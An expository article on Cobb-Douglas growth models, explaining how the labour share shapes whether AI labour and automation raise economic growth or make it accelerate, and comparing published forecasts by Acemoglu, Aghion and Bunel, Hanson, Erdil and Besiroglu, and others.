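# AI labour in a Cobb-Douglas economy: how the labour share affects whether automation accelerates growth

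## What the labour share does in a production function

The Cobb-Douglas production function is a formula that relates an economy's output to its capital and labour. Economists have used it for about a century to study wages, investment and growth, and more recently to ask what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) could do people's work. AI that does someone's job counts as labour in the formula, but firms can buy more of it, as they do with machines. Growth might then settle at a higher rate or keep rising, depending in part on the exponent on labour. In a competitive economy, that exponent equals the labour share, the fraction of national income that workers receive.

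The formula is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is productivity, a catch-all for technology and organisation. The number α lies between zero and one. Because the two exponents add up to one, doubling both inputs doubles output. Each exponent is an elasticity: 1% more labour, with capital unchanged, raises output by about (1−α)%.

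Take α = 0.4, so that labour's exponent is 0.6. Doubling labour alone multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, a gain of 52%. Doubling capital alone gives 2^0.4, a gain of 32%. The extra workers add less than the first ones did because they have to share the same machines, and even ten times the labour yields only about four times the output. The function also has an elasticity of substitution of one, which means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use 1% more capital per worker. (If substitution is harder than that, the scarcer input holds output back, a case that has its own section below.)

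The Cobb-Douglas function is named after the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas, who met at Amherst College in 1927. Douglas had plotted employment, capital and output in American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922. As Douglas (1967) recalled in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, the output curve ran between the other two, nearer to labour, and he asked Cobb for a function that would fit this pattern. Their fit gave labour an exponent of about 0.75, and separate income statistics put labour's share of manufacturing value added at 74.1%. They published in 1928, to a hostile reception. The function was older than their paper. Biddle (2012), in *Retrospectives*, credits it to Knut Wicksell and considers the statistical estimation to be what was new, while Humphrey (1997), in *Algebraic Production Functions and Their Uses Before Cobb-Douglas*, also finds it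 in the work of J. H. von Thünen.

### Why the exponent equals labour's share of income

The near-match between 0.75 and 74.1% is what economic theory predicts under competition. A competitive firm keeps hiring until one more worker would add only as much output as the wage costs. In the Cobb-Douglas function, one more worker adds (1−α) × Y/L. Setting the wage w equal to that amount and multiplying by the number of workers gives

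wL / Y = 1−α

Labour receives a fixed fraction of output, whatever the quantities of labour and capital. Suppose ten workers produce 1,000 units and labour's exponent is 0.6. Each worker earns 60 units, so the wage bill is 600, or 60% of output. If ten more workers arrive and capital stays the same, output rises to about 1,516 and the wage falls to about 45, but the wage bill rises to about 909, which is still 60%.

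Economists often use this argument in reverse, estimating the exponent from the accounts. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) used payroll's share of value added as labour's exponent. This gave a capital exponent of about 0.45 for the United States economy as a whole and about 0.20 for research and development organisations. On these figures, research depends on labour far more than the economy as a whole does, so a model with a research sector needs a separate exponent for it.

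Labour's income share can fall below its exponent when a firm has market power and pays workers less than they add to output. The fixed share is also a strong restriction, since no change in A can move income from workers to the owners of capital. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note in *AI and jobs* that this made the function a poor tool for explaining the fall in labour shares across rich countries since the 1980s.

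### Saving, depreciation and long-run growth

So far capital has been a given quantity, but an economy makes its capital out of its own output. Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), built the standard model of this process, with Cobb-Douglas as one of three worked examples. People save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into new capital. Solow measured output net of depreciation; with wear and tear written out, at a rate δ, the rule is

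dK/dt = sY − δK

Suppose productivity and labour stay constant. With α = 0.4, doubling the capital stock raises output, and therefore saving, by 32%, but it doubles the amount of capital that wears out each year. Whatever the saving rate, depreciation eventually equals saving and the capital stock stops growing. At a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5% a year, that happens when capital equals four years' output. Doubling the saving rate would eventually raise output by about 59%, after which growth would stop again.

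A one-time doubling of labour raises output by 52% at once. Some of the extra output is invested, so capital gradually doubles too, and output ends up at twice its old level. Labour's exponent therefore determines how much of the gain comes immediately, but output would eventually double with any exponent.

Lasting growth in output per person needs rising productivity. Let A grow at the rate g_A and labour at the rate n. The production function then gives

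g_Y = g_A + α × g_K + (1−α) × n

where g_Y and g_K are the growth rates of output and capital. In the long run capital and output must grow at the same rate. If capital grew faster, output per unit of capital would fall, saving would add proportionally less to the stock, and capital would slow down. Putting g_K = g_Y into the equation and rearranging gives the growth of output per person:

g_Y − n = g_A / (1−α)

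With productivity growth of 1% a year and a labour exponent of 0.6, output per person grows by about 1.67% a year. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from the same formula. (Anyone who checks it against Solow will find a different expression for output there, n + αg/(1−α), which omits the direct contribution of productivity. Saving is a fixed fraction of output in that model, so output has to grow as fast as capital, at n + g/(1−α).)

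The division by 1−α comes from the feedback between output and capital. A 1% rise in productivity raises output by 1%, and capital eventually rises by 1% too. That capital adds another 0.4% to output, which leads to 0.4% more capital and a further 0.16% of output. These shrinking rounds add up to 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1/0.6, or about 1.67%. A lower labour exponent makes each round of feedback larger and so raises the total.

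### Human labour and AI labour

The rounds shrink because higher output leads to more machines but not more people. Solow stated this assumption in a footnote: "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor." *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) rests much of its case on this point. It argues that labour is unusual in being both a main driver of production and something that reinvestment cannot increase. On this account, electricity and computers could transform the economy without making growth accelerate because they gave people better tools but didn't increase the supply of people.

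AI labour can remove that restriction. If a firm can spend part of its output on AI systems that do what workers do, then 1% more output can pay for 1% more capital and 1% more labour. With constant returns to scale, these raise output by another 1%. The gains no longer shrink with each round of reinvestment, so the economy doesn't approach a ceiling and can keep growing even with A fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by giving labour its own investment equation alongside the one for capital, with a cost per AI worker and a depreciation rate. Growth can still be slow, or even negative, if AI workers cost too much or wear out too fast.

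It disappears only if AI is used to make more AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) compares two versions of a model in which AI production requires some labour that AI could replace and some that it couldn't. As the AI sector becomes more productive, makers of final goods adopt AI until they have replaced all the labour they can. Growth then stalls if only people make AI, but continues, with steadily widening wage inequality, if the AI sector also uses its own output.

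### Three meanings of "the labour share"

While people do all the work, labour's exponent and people's share of income are the same number. Once AI does some of the work, "the labour share" can refer to any of three numbers:

- the exponent on effective labour, meaning human and AI labour combined;
- the exponent on the tasks that still need people;
- the share of income that people receive for their work.

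Suppose α is still 0.4, so the exponent on effective labour is 0.6. Labour performs many equally important tasks, themselves combined in Cobb-Douglas form, and AI can do half of them as well as a person can. The tasks that still need people together have an exponent of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. There are 100 workers, and AI supplies labour equal to 20 more. The efficient arrangement spreads these 120 worker-equivalents evenly over the tasks, so 60 people do the half that AI can't do and 40 work beside the AI on the other half. Each worker-equivalent earns the same, since people can move between tasks. Human and AI labour together earn 60% of income. People supply 100 of the 120 units, so they get 50%, and the AI's owners get the remaining 10%.

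So one economy has labour shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. If AI labour becomes more plentiful, both exponents stay where they are and people's income share moves:

| AI labour, beside 100 workers | People's income share if AI can do half the tasks | People's income share if AI can do every task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 900 | 30% | 6% |

With half the tasks open to AI, people's share of income stops falling at 30%, the exponent on their own tasks. By then AI does all the work in the other half. If AI can do every task, people's share can fall towards zero. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) analyses a version of this second case in which firms can turn capital into either equipment or robots that add directly to the workforce. The exponent on combined human and robot labour stays at 1−α while people's share of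 income goes to zero.

The share can fall without a lasting fall in wages. With 20 units of AI labour, wages drop by about 7% at first, because more workers share the same capital, but recover once capital has also grown by a fifth. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population, whose arrival leaves wages unchanged after capital has adjusted.

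For long-run growth, the exponent that matters is the one on tasks that still need people, because investment can't enlarge that part of production. Income data can overstate or understate this exponent. In the table's second row, people earn half of all income, although the tasks that depend on them have an exponent of only 0.3, or zero if AI can do everything. Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy where machines build machines without human help, while consumer goods still come from a Cobb-Douglas mix of machines and people. Labour's share stays at 1−α there, however fast the machines multiply. They set this aside as a special case, but it shows that a stable labour share doesn't rule out very rapid growth.

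### Steady, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Faster growth" covers several paths that look alike in their early years. Let y stand for output, and let the growth rate be (dy/dt)/y.

**Steady exponential growth** follows dy/dt = a × y, where y is output and a is constant. At 2% a year, output doubles every 35 years. An economy's growth rate can jump from 2% to 10% and its growth can still be steady and exponential at the new rate.

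In **double-exponential growth**, output y grows at a rate g, which itself grows at a constant rate h, so dy/dt = g × y and dg/dt = h × g. If g starts at 2% a year and h is also 2%, g passes 5% after about 50 years. The growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date.

**Hyperbolic growth** follows dy/dt = a × y^p, with p above one. (With p equal to one, the equation gives steady exponential growth again.) The growth rate is now a × y^(p−1), so it rises with the level of output itself. Starting from y₀, the solution reaches infinity at the date

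t* = 1 / [(p−1) × a × y₀^(p−1)]

With p = 2, a = 0.02 and y₀ = 1, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third a little over six, and the solution becomes infinite at t* = 50 years. By then the steady economy has grown 2.7-fold and the double-exponential one 5.6-fold. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so t* is best read as a date by which the equation must have stopped describing the economy.

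Aghion and colleagues call an explosion "Type I" when growth rates rise without bound but stay finite, and "Type II" when output becomes infinite at a finite date. Here "explosive" means hyperbolic. Erdil and Besiroglu instead apply the word to any year in which gross world product exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, so steady growth of 35% a year would qualify without accelerating.

The exponent p links these paths to the production function, and the link is simplest if y stands for capital instead of output. With productivity and human labour fixed, and depreciation left out, capital grows by an amount proportional to K^α, so p is 0.4 in the running example and growth slows. (The exponent for output is different, but it is below, at or above one whenever capital's is.) If output can also pay for AI labour, and AI labour grows in step with capital, p rises to one minus the exponent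 on the tasks that still need people, which is 0.7 when AI does half of labour's tasks. When no task needs a person, p reaches one, and growth is steady if A is constant and double-exponential if A grows at a constant rate. For p to exceed one, A must rise with investment, as it does when a larger economy pays for more research. Aghion and colleagues show that this feedback can produce hyperbolic growth even while some tasks still need people.

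## The view that automation raises growth without accelerating it

Economists' standard model of automation has no feedback from investment to productivity. Joseph Zeira published it in 1998, and Aghion and colleagues start from a simplified version. Output comes from many tasks, which combine in Cobb-Douglas form, each with its own exponent. People do some and machines do the others. When firms automate a task, a unit of capital does what a unit of labour did. People still save a constant fraction of output, and productivity still grows at a constant rate set outside the model. Automation raises the growth rate to a new level, where it stays.

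### How automating tasks changes the growth rate

Before AI, the exponents on capital's tasks add up to α and those on labour's tasks to 1−α. Suppose machines take over a fraction f of labour's tasks. The exponents on those tasks now belong to capital, so the human exponent falls to

(1−α) × (1−f)

and capital's exponent rises to α + (1−α)f. Firms spread their capital over a longer list of tasks and their workers over a shorter one, but the production function is still Cobb-Douglas. In the long run, output per person therefore grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by the new human exponent:

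g_Y − n = g_A / [(1−α)(1−f)]

Output still rises in a series of shrinking rounds, but the rounds shrink more slowly. With a labour exponent of 0.6 and half of labour's tasks automated, capital's exponent is 0.7. A 1% rise in productivity then raises output by 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 3.3%, compared with 1.67% when people do all of labour's tasks.

The table uses productivity growth of 1.2% a year, a labour exponent of 0.6, a constant population, a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%. It leaves out any one-off jump in output at the moment of automation.

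| Fraction of labour's tasks automated (f) | Human exponent | Growth just afterwards | Growth after 25 years | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 3.1% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

Growth would take a very long time to reach the 20% in the last row. An economy that saves a fifth of its output can only grow that fast if its capital stock is worth less than a year's output, and at the start it is worth almost three years'. Productivity growth of 1.2% a year closes that gap slowly, so growth takes more than 80 years to reach even 10%. A low human exponent raises the eventual growth rate but also makes it take longer to reach. Growth rises a little every year throughout this period, and people living through it could easily mistake the rise for lasting acceleration.

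For growth to go on accelerating, f has to keep rising or productivity has to respond. If firms automated half of the remaining tasks every decade, the long-run growth rate would double every decade. The other route is AI that does research and so raises g_A itself. (At f = 1 the formula divides by zero, and machine workers that replace people fully need separate treatment.)

### Two centuries of automation

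Supporters of this view see AI as a continuation of past automation. Aghion and colleagues describe a process that has run for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. Self-driving cars follow from autopilots and computer-controlled engines, and AI radiology reports follow from MRI scanners. AI now extends automation to non-routine and highly skilled work. Aghion and colleagues point out an advantage of seeing AI this way: past growth, which was steady, becomes evidence about future growth.

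Zeira's formula doesn't fit that history. If automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, f should have risen, and so should the growth rate and capital's share of income. But both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Something must have offset the effect of automation, and Aghion and colleagues discuss two possibilities.

Two models show how automation could continue without accelerating growth. In one, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, economies invent new tasks for people while they automate old ones, so the automated fraction of all tasks can stay constant. The other drops the Cobb-Douglas assumption and makes tasks hard to substitute for one another. Automated goods then become so cheap that spending shifts towards whatever people still make. In a simulation of this case, no tasks are automated at first, and firms automate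 a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth is steady, and capital's share of income levels off at about a third even though machines end up doing almost all tasks.

The historical argument therefore depends on new tasks offsetting the automated ones, and new tasks keep the human exponent up only if people do them. A loom couldn't learn the jobs that the textile boom created, but AI that learns new tasks about as quickly as workers do would take those over too, and f would rise. Two hundred years of steady growth are good evidence that new work replaced the old when machines were narrow, but weaker evidence that it would do so with more general machines.

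Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimate the size of the effect by comparing AI with two earlier waves of technology. Labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War, 3.1% during the spread of electricity in the 1920s and early 1930s, and 1.4% after that. In the United States it grew by 1.4% a year before the information technology boom, 2.2% during the boom and 1.0% afterwards. If AI has a similar effect, it would add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. In both earlier waves, growth fell back once the technology had spread, and Aghion and Bunel expect the same of AI in the production of goods and services. This effect is smaller than Zeira's, because it permanently raises the level of output but not the growth rate.

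The comparison also includes a delay. Factories got little out of electricity for about thirty years because they kept the layout of water-powered mills, with every machine lined up along one central shaft. Productivity rose only when each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the floor.

### When AI labour grows at its own rate

Zeira's machines are ordinary capital, so their number depends on saving. AI labour also grows for reasons that have little to do with the saving rate, such as faster chips and more efficient software. Suppose that AI performs a fraction f of labour's tasks and that AI labour, C, grows at a rate g_C set outside the model. Effective labour is then C^f × L^(1−f), apart from a constant, and output grows at

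g_Y = g_A + α × g_K + (1−α) × [f × g_C + (1−f) × n]

At first capital grows no faster than it did before. AI labour therefore adds (1−α) × f × g_C to growth, which the labour exponent scales down. Faster growth in output means more saving, however, and capital speeds up until it grows as fast as output. Setting g_K equal to g_Y, with a constant population, gives

g_Y = g_A / (1−α) + f × g_C

The labour exponent, 1−α, cancels out of AI's contribution. It multiplies the initial effect by 1−α, and the feedback through capital then multiplies the result by 1/(1−α).

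Suppose AI does a quarter of labour's tasks and AI labour grows by 20% a year, in an economy that was growing at 2%. With a labour exponent of 0.6, the immediate gain is 0.6 × 0.25 × 20 = 3 percentage points, so growth jumps to 5%. At the saving and depreciation rates used above, it reaches about 5.8% after ten years and eventually settles at 7%. If labour's exponent were 0.4, AI would add only two points at first, but still five in the end. The labour share therefore matters for predicting next year's growth but not, at least through this effect, for predicting growth in the distant future.

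The formula applies once AI does all the work in its tasks, which in this example requires at least one unit of AI labour for every three workers. Until then, AI's weight is only its share of effective labour, which is smaller than f, so AI's contribution to growth starts low and rises.

Growth is steady here as long as g_C is constant. If AI labour comes from investment instead, it can grow only as fast as output in the long run. Substituting g_C = g_Y into the last equation and rearranging gives Zeira's formula again. Anyone who forecasts acceleration therefore has to explain why the growth rate of AI labour would keep rising, or why people would stop being needed at all.

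### The estimates of 2024

Two forecasts published in 2024 put numbers on this view, and economists have argued about them ever since. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relied on a result known as Hulten's theorem. If an activity accounts for 10% of the economy and its costs fall by 20%, the economy can produce about 2% more with the same resources. For AI this becomes

productivity gain = exposed tasks × share worth automating × labour cost saving × labour share

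Productivity here means total factor productivity, the A in the production function. The formula includes the labour share because the experiments measured savings in workers' time, and labour is only part of the cost of a task. Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and found a gain ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
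| Share of these worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The ratios come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that lets readers enter their own numbers in the formula. Most of the gap comes from the first two rows, which concern how much work AI can do and how soon using it will be profitable, and almost none comes from the labour share.

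To identify exposed tasks, Acemoglu used a study in which GPT-4 rated about 19,000 work tasks, and counted only those where AI could affect more than half of the activities involved. The 60% figure in the other estimate comes from a study of human abilities rather than tasks. Aghion and Bunel treat its share of tasks as a share of GDP, which is safe only if exposure isn't concentrated in a few industries.

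Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's both take the share of tasks worth automating from one study of computer vision, which found that AI would pay for itself in 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu uses that figure as the baseline for all kinds of AI. Aghion and Bunel object that this amounts to assuming the cost of AI won't fall for ten years. They assume computing costs fall by 22% a year, in line with recent experience, which raises the share to about 50%.

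The estimates of cost savings come from three experiments. Customer service agents with an AI assistant worked 14% faster on average, professionals doing short writing tasks with ChatGPT were 40% faster, and programmers with GitHub Copilot were 55.8% faster at a standard exercise. Acemoglu averaged the first two and excluded the third because Copilot had been trained on that kind of exercise. Aghion and Bunel used all three, but took 25% for the customer service agents because their gains grew after the first month. Their central estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, with a range from 0.07 when every input is at its lowest plausible value to 1.24 when every input is at its highest.

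Acemoglu considered even 0.66% an upper bound, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Many other tasks depend on context and have no such measure. He assumed that AI would save only a quarter as much on those tasks, which lowered the total to 0.53%. Assuming bigger cost savings or cheaper computing raised his estimate only to about 0.9%.

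These are gains in productivity, and GDP rises by more once firms have invested in response. If capital grows in proportion, a 0.66% productivity gain becomes a GDP gain of about 1.16%, which is what dividing by a labour share of 0.57 would give. The forecast multiplies by the labour share to get from labour costs to productivity, then in effect divides by it to get from productivity to GDP, so the labour share nearly cancels out, as it did in the long-run effect of AI labour.

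### What the formula leaves out

The cost-saving formula and the formula for AI labour both multiply the labour share by a fraction of tasks and by a third term. That term is a one-time saving in the cost-saving formula, but in the other it is the growth of AI labour, which recurs every year. The difference is large even for a small fraction of tasks. If AI completely took over 4.6% of labour's tasks (Acemoglu's figure for the work it will affect) and AI labour grew by 20% a year, this would eventually add 0.046 × 20 = 0.9 percentage points to growth each year. The cost-saving method gives a rise in GDP of about 1.2% over the whole decade.

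That comparison favours AI because it assumes that AI performs whole tasks without help, although the experiments studied people working with an assistant, and that the economy can always make good use of more output from the same 4.6% of tasks. But it shows that the low estimate depends on the assumed cost saving. Hulten's theorem correctly values a given cost saving, at least while the saving is small, but it doesn't determine how large the saving will be. An estimate from experiments with early chatbots doesn't include the AI workers that firms will be able to afford later.

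The estimates also explicitly leave out AI's effects on research. Acemoglu excluded them because he thought large-scale scientific advances from AI were unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel limited their figures to goods and services. They expected AI to raise productivity growth permanently by helping to produce new ideas, but found the size of this effect hard to estimate.

### Where the debate stood in late 2026

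陈 (2026), in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*, reports a speech of 10 September 2026 in which Philippe Aghion called 0.68 points a year only a lower bound. He said new ideas could add at least 0.4 points, for a total of about 1.08 points a year over the next decade. He said this depended on competition policy, education and labour-market institutions, and cited the information technology boom as a warning, because its most successful firms came to dominate their industries, fewer new firms entered, and productivity growth dropped. His total is more than 50% higher than the 2024 estimate, but it still implies a higher growth rate rather than an accelerating one.

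In October 2026, Daron Acemoglu accepted that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suggested that AI labs may be creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence (Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). In the 2024 paper, he had already linked larger productivity gains to AI that creates new tasks for workers, but doubted that AI research was aimed at this.

Other economists have pushed the same formula much further. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, multiply the labour share by the tasks that AI affects, its actual use in them and the gain from each use. Their three scenarios run to 2030 and carry no probabilities:

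- modest change: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.7% higher productivity, with GDP 1.6% higher than without AI;
- substantial change: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 3%, with GDP 8.3% higher;
- extreme change: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%, with GDP 32% higher and growing by 15% a year.

Growth can thus reach 15% a year without a research explosion if AI spreads fast enough. But the share of tasks affected and the use of AI in them both follow S-shaped curves, so the boost from adoption fades as they level off. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects a much smaller boost that leaves GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Growth eventually returns to its old trend, except for a lasting 0.04 percentage points a year from a shift towards faster-growing industries.

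In the substantial change scenario, wages would end up about 5.5% higher if the supply of capital adjusted fully, and this figure again does not depend on the labour share. By 2030 they are only 1.9% higher, because capital is still scarce and its owners receive part of the gain. Research adds little by then, since even in the extreme change scenario the stock of ideas is just 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. The true effect is probably larger, because the model keeps research spending at the same share of GDP with or without AI, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they omit some of the feedback between research and automation.

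Economists who doubt that growth will accelerate no longer necessarily doubt the technology. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. That would be at least twice the 2% a year that Korinek and colleagues assume for the United States without AI. Adding the 2024 estimates to the same 2% gives growth of only about 2–3%.

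We can't yet tell from the economic data which of these forecasts is right. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI has had a small effect on American productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. It also finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. With so little use, every version of the formula gives a small number, however capable AI turns out to be.

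## The view that machine workers make growth accelerate

Economists who expect growth to accelerate start by assuming that no task still needs people, a case the formula for partial automation can't handle. They suppose firms can buy a machine that does anything a worker does, and ask when firms would buy it and how fast the economy would then grow.

The model goes back to 2001, when Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, let computers take over human jobs as well as help people do them. Trammell and Korinek restate it in a simpler form:

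Y = A × (zK)^α × [L + θ_R × (1−z)K]^(1−α)

Owners use a fraction z of their capital as equipment, such as tools, buildings and ordinary computers, and the rest as machine workers, which do exactly what people do in every job. A unit of capital provides θ_R machine workers, so each one takes 1/θ_R units of capital.

### When a machine worker is worth building

Suppose that all capital is still equipment. One more unit of equipment adds αY/K to output. The same unit of capital, turned into machine workers, adds (1−α) × θ_R × Y/L. Machine workers are the better investment once

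K/L > α / [(1−α) × θ_R]

or, in terms of price, once a machine worker costs less than capital per worker multiplied by (1−α)/α.

A higher labour share raises this break-even price by raising the wage that a machine worker saves and by lowering the return on equipment, which is the alternative use of the money. Erdil and Besiroglu put US capital in 2019 at about $70 trillion, output at $20 trillion and the workforce at 180 million, which gives $389,000 of capital per worker. The table shows what these figures imply. Its last column is based on the assumptions that a machine worker costs $2 million, that this price never falls, and that capital per worker grows by 2% a year.

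| Labour exponent | Yearly pay per worker | Break-even price, if machine workers last as long as other capital | Break-even price, if they lose 25% of their value a year | Years until a $2 million machine worker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $56,000 | $389,000 | $162,000 | 83 |
| 0.6 | $67,000 | $583,000 | $212,000 | 62 |
| 0.7 | $78,000 | $907,000 | $272,000 | 40 |

(Other capital loses 5% a year in both price columns.)

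Trammell and Korinek conclude from this that if a machine that can do all work is possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make it profitable, even if the machine never improves. If it doesn't improve, the labour share matters a great deal, since raising labour's exponent from 0.6 to 0.7 makes the machine profitable 22 years sooner. If the price of machine workers halved every two years instead, the same change would make them profitable only about a year sooner.

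Hanson points out that falling prices also give firms a reason to wait. A machine whose price halves every two years loses 29% of its resale value in the first year, even if it still works well. The buyer has to earn back that loss, so the lower break-even prices are the better guide for computer hardware.

In this simple version, every job becomes open to machines at the same moment. Hanson also worked out a version in which people's advantage over computers varies from job to job, and machines take over gradually. This can still be quick. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines could go from a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years. (This assumes that people's advantage is three times as large at the end of that range as at the beginning.)

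### Why output becomes proportional to capital

Past the break-even point, owners divide their capital so that equipment and machine workers earn the same return. This keeps the ratio of equipment to effective labour constant. Equipment is then α × (K + L/θ_R), and effective labour is (1−α) × (θ_R × K + L). Putting both into the production function gives

Y = m × (K + L/θ_R), where m = A × α^α × (1−α)^(1−α) × θ_R^(1−α)

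The term L/θ_R is the capital needed to replace the whole human workforce with machines. As capital accumulates, this term becomes negligible by comparison, and output becomes proportional to capital. Doubling the capital stock then doubles output, whereas before machine workers it raised output by only 32% with α = 0.4. Returns to capital no longer diminish, because new equipment comes with new machine workers to use it. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) shows that this constant return to capital holds for any production function with constant returns to scale, not just Cobb-Douglas, as long as firms can freely add both kinds of capital.

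If people save a fraction s of output, the capital stock grows at the rate

g = s × m − δ

With A and θ_R fixed, this is constant, so growth is steady. If A rises at a constant rate, so does m, and growth becomes double-exponential. The same rise in A gave only steady growth while people did all the work. A fixed input such as land would bring back diminishing returns, and research that speeds up as the economy grows could make growth hyperbolic.

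While people's share of income falls towards zero, the wage stops rising with the capital stock, because a firm can always buy a machine worker instead. The wage equals m/θ_R, so it rises only if A grows more than α times as fast as θ_R. With α = 0.4 and θ_R growing by 20% a year, A would have to grow by more than 8% a year for the wage to rise. Hanson notes that people's total income could still rise quickly if they kept a constant fraction of the capital.

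A machine worker can be worth buying without being cheap enough to sustain growth. With a labour exponent of 0.6, m is 11.4% at the break-even price of $583,000. A saving rate of 20% would then add 2.3% to the capital stock each year, less than the 5% that wears out. Machine workers could sustain growth by themselves only if their price fell below about $158,000. Between these two prices, firms would use machine workers, but growth would still depend on rising productivity.

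### Hanson's original estimate

Hanson's own calculation is more cautious than the restated model in one respect and bolder in another. He assumed diminishing returns even when all inputs grow together, with exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for ordinary computers and 0.5 for all other capital, including education and training. The human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Before machine workers, output grows at

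(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

Once machines can do labour's work, labour's exponent moves over to computers:

(1 + 0.27 × 35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

The growth rate jumps tenfold and then holds steady, rather than continuing to rise. The jump depends almost entirely on the assumption that computer prices keep falling. If they stopped falling once machine workers arrived, the second formula would give a growth rate of 1/0.23, or about 4.3%, the same as before.

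Two of Hanson's variations show how much the remaining human exponent matters. In the first, customers insist on human service in some jobs, so labour keeps an exponent of 0.05 and growth is about 31% instead of 45%. In the second, technology improves with production experience. Cutting the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 in this version shortens the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. This small change has a large effect because Hanson chose learning rates that match past growth, and those rates put the economy very close to the point where returns stop diminishing.

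### The growth rate when firms can buy AI workers

Erdil and Besiroglu's separate investment equation for AI workers leads to the same formula for g. Write a for labour's exponent (a = 1−α), c for the cost of an AI worker and C for the number of AI workers, and suppose that these far outnumber people. A fraction x of investment goes to AI workers and the rest to other capital:

dC/dt = x × sY/c − δC

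dK/dt = (1−x) × sY − δK

In steady growth both stocks grow at the same rate, so there must be x/[(1−x) × c] AI workers per unit of capital. Putting this ratio into the production function, Y = A × C^a × K^(1−a), gives the growth rate

g = sA × x^a × (1−x)^(1−a) × c^(−a) − δ

The best choice is x = a, which means that the fraction of investment going to AI workers should equal labour's exponent. The growth rate is then

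g = sA × a^a × (1−a)^(1−a) × c^(−a) − δ

This is the restated Hanson model again, with c in place of 1/θ_R.

A higher labour share now makes growth faster, because it is the exponent on the input that has become cheap. This reverses the result under partial automation, where a lower exponent on human tasks meant faster growth. A higher share also makes growth more sensitive to the cost of AI, c. A tenfold fall in c multiplies the gross growth rate (before subtracting depreciation) by 10^a, which is 3.2 for an exponent of 0.5, 4.0 for 0.6 and 5.0 for 0.7. The next table uses the 2019 figures, a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5% for everything, including AI workers.

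| Cost of an AI worker | Growth if a = 0.5 | Growth if a = 0.6 | Growth if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| $30,000 | 5.3% | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| $10,000 | 12.8% | 21.2% | 35.2% |

The table also shows that ordinary productivity growth would accelerate capital growth only gradually. If A rose by 1.2% a year, capital growth would increase from 21% to only about 25% after ten years. But if better software also cut the cost of an AI worker by 20% a year, including on machines already in use, capital growth would pass 100% within the decade.

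### Erdil and Besiroglu's calibration

Erdil and Besiroglu use a labour exponent of 0.7 and ask what would make the economy grow by 30% a year. Ignoring depreciation, they find the condition

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

For growth to become explosive at a saving rate of 20%, an AI worker must cost no more than about $15,000. They estimate that it would cost $15,000, assuming that AI software is as efficient as the human brain, that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and that the software runs on Nvidia's H100 chip. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, they consider explosive growth unlikely at those hardware prices.

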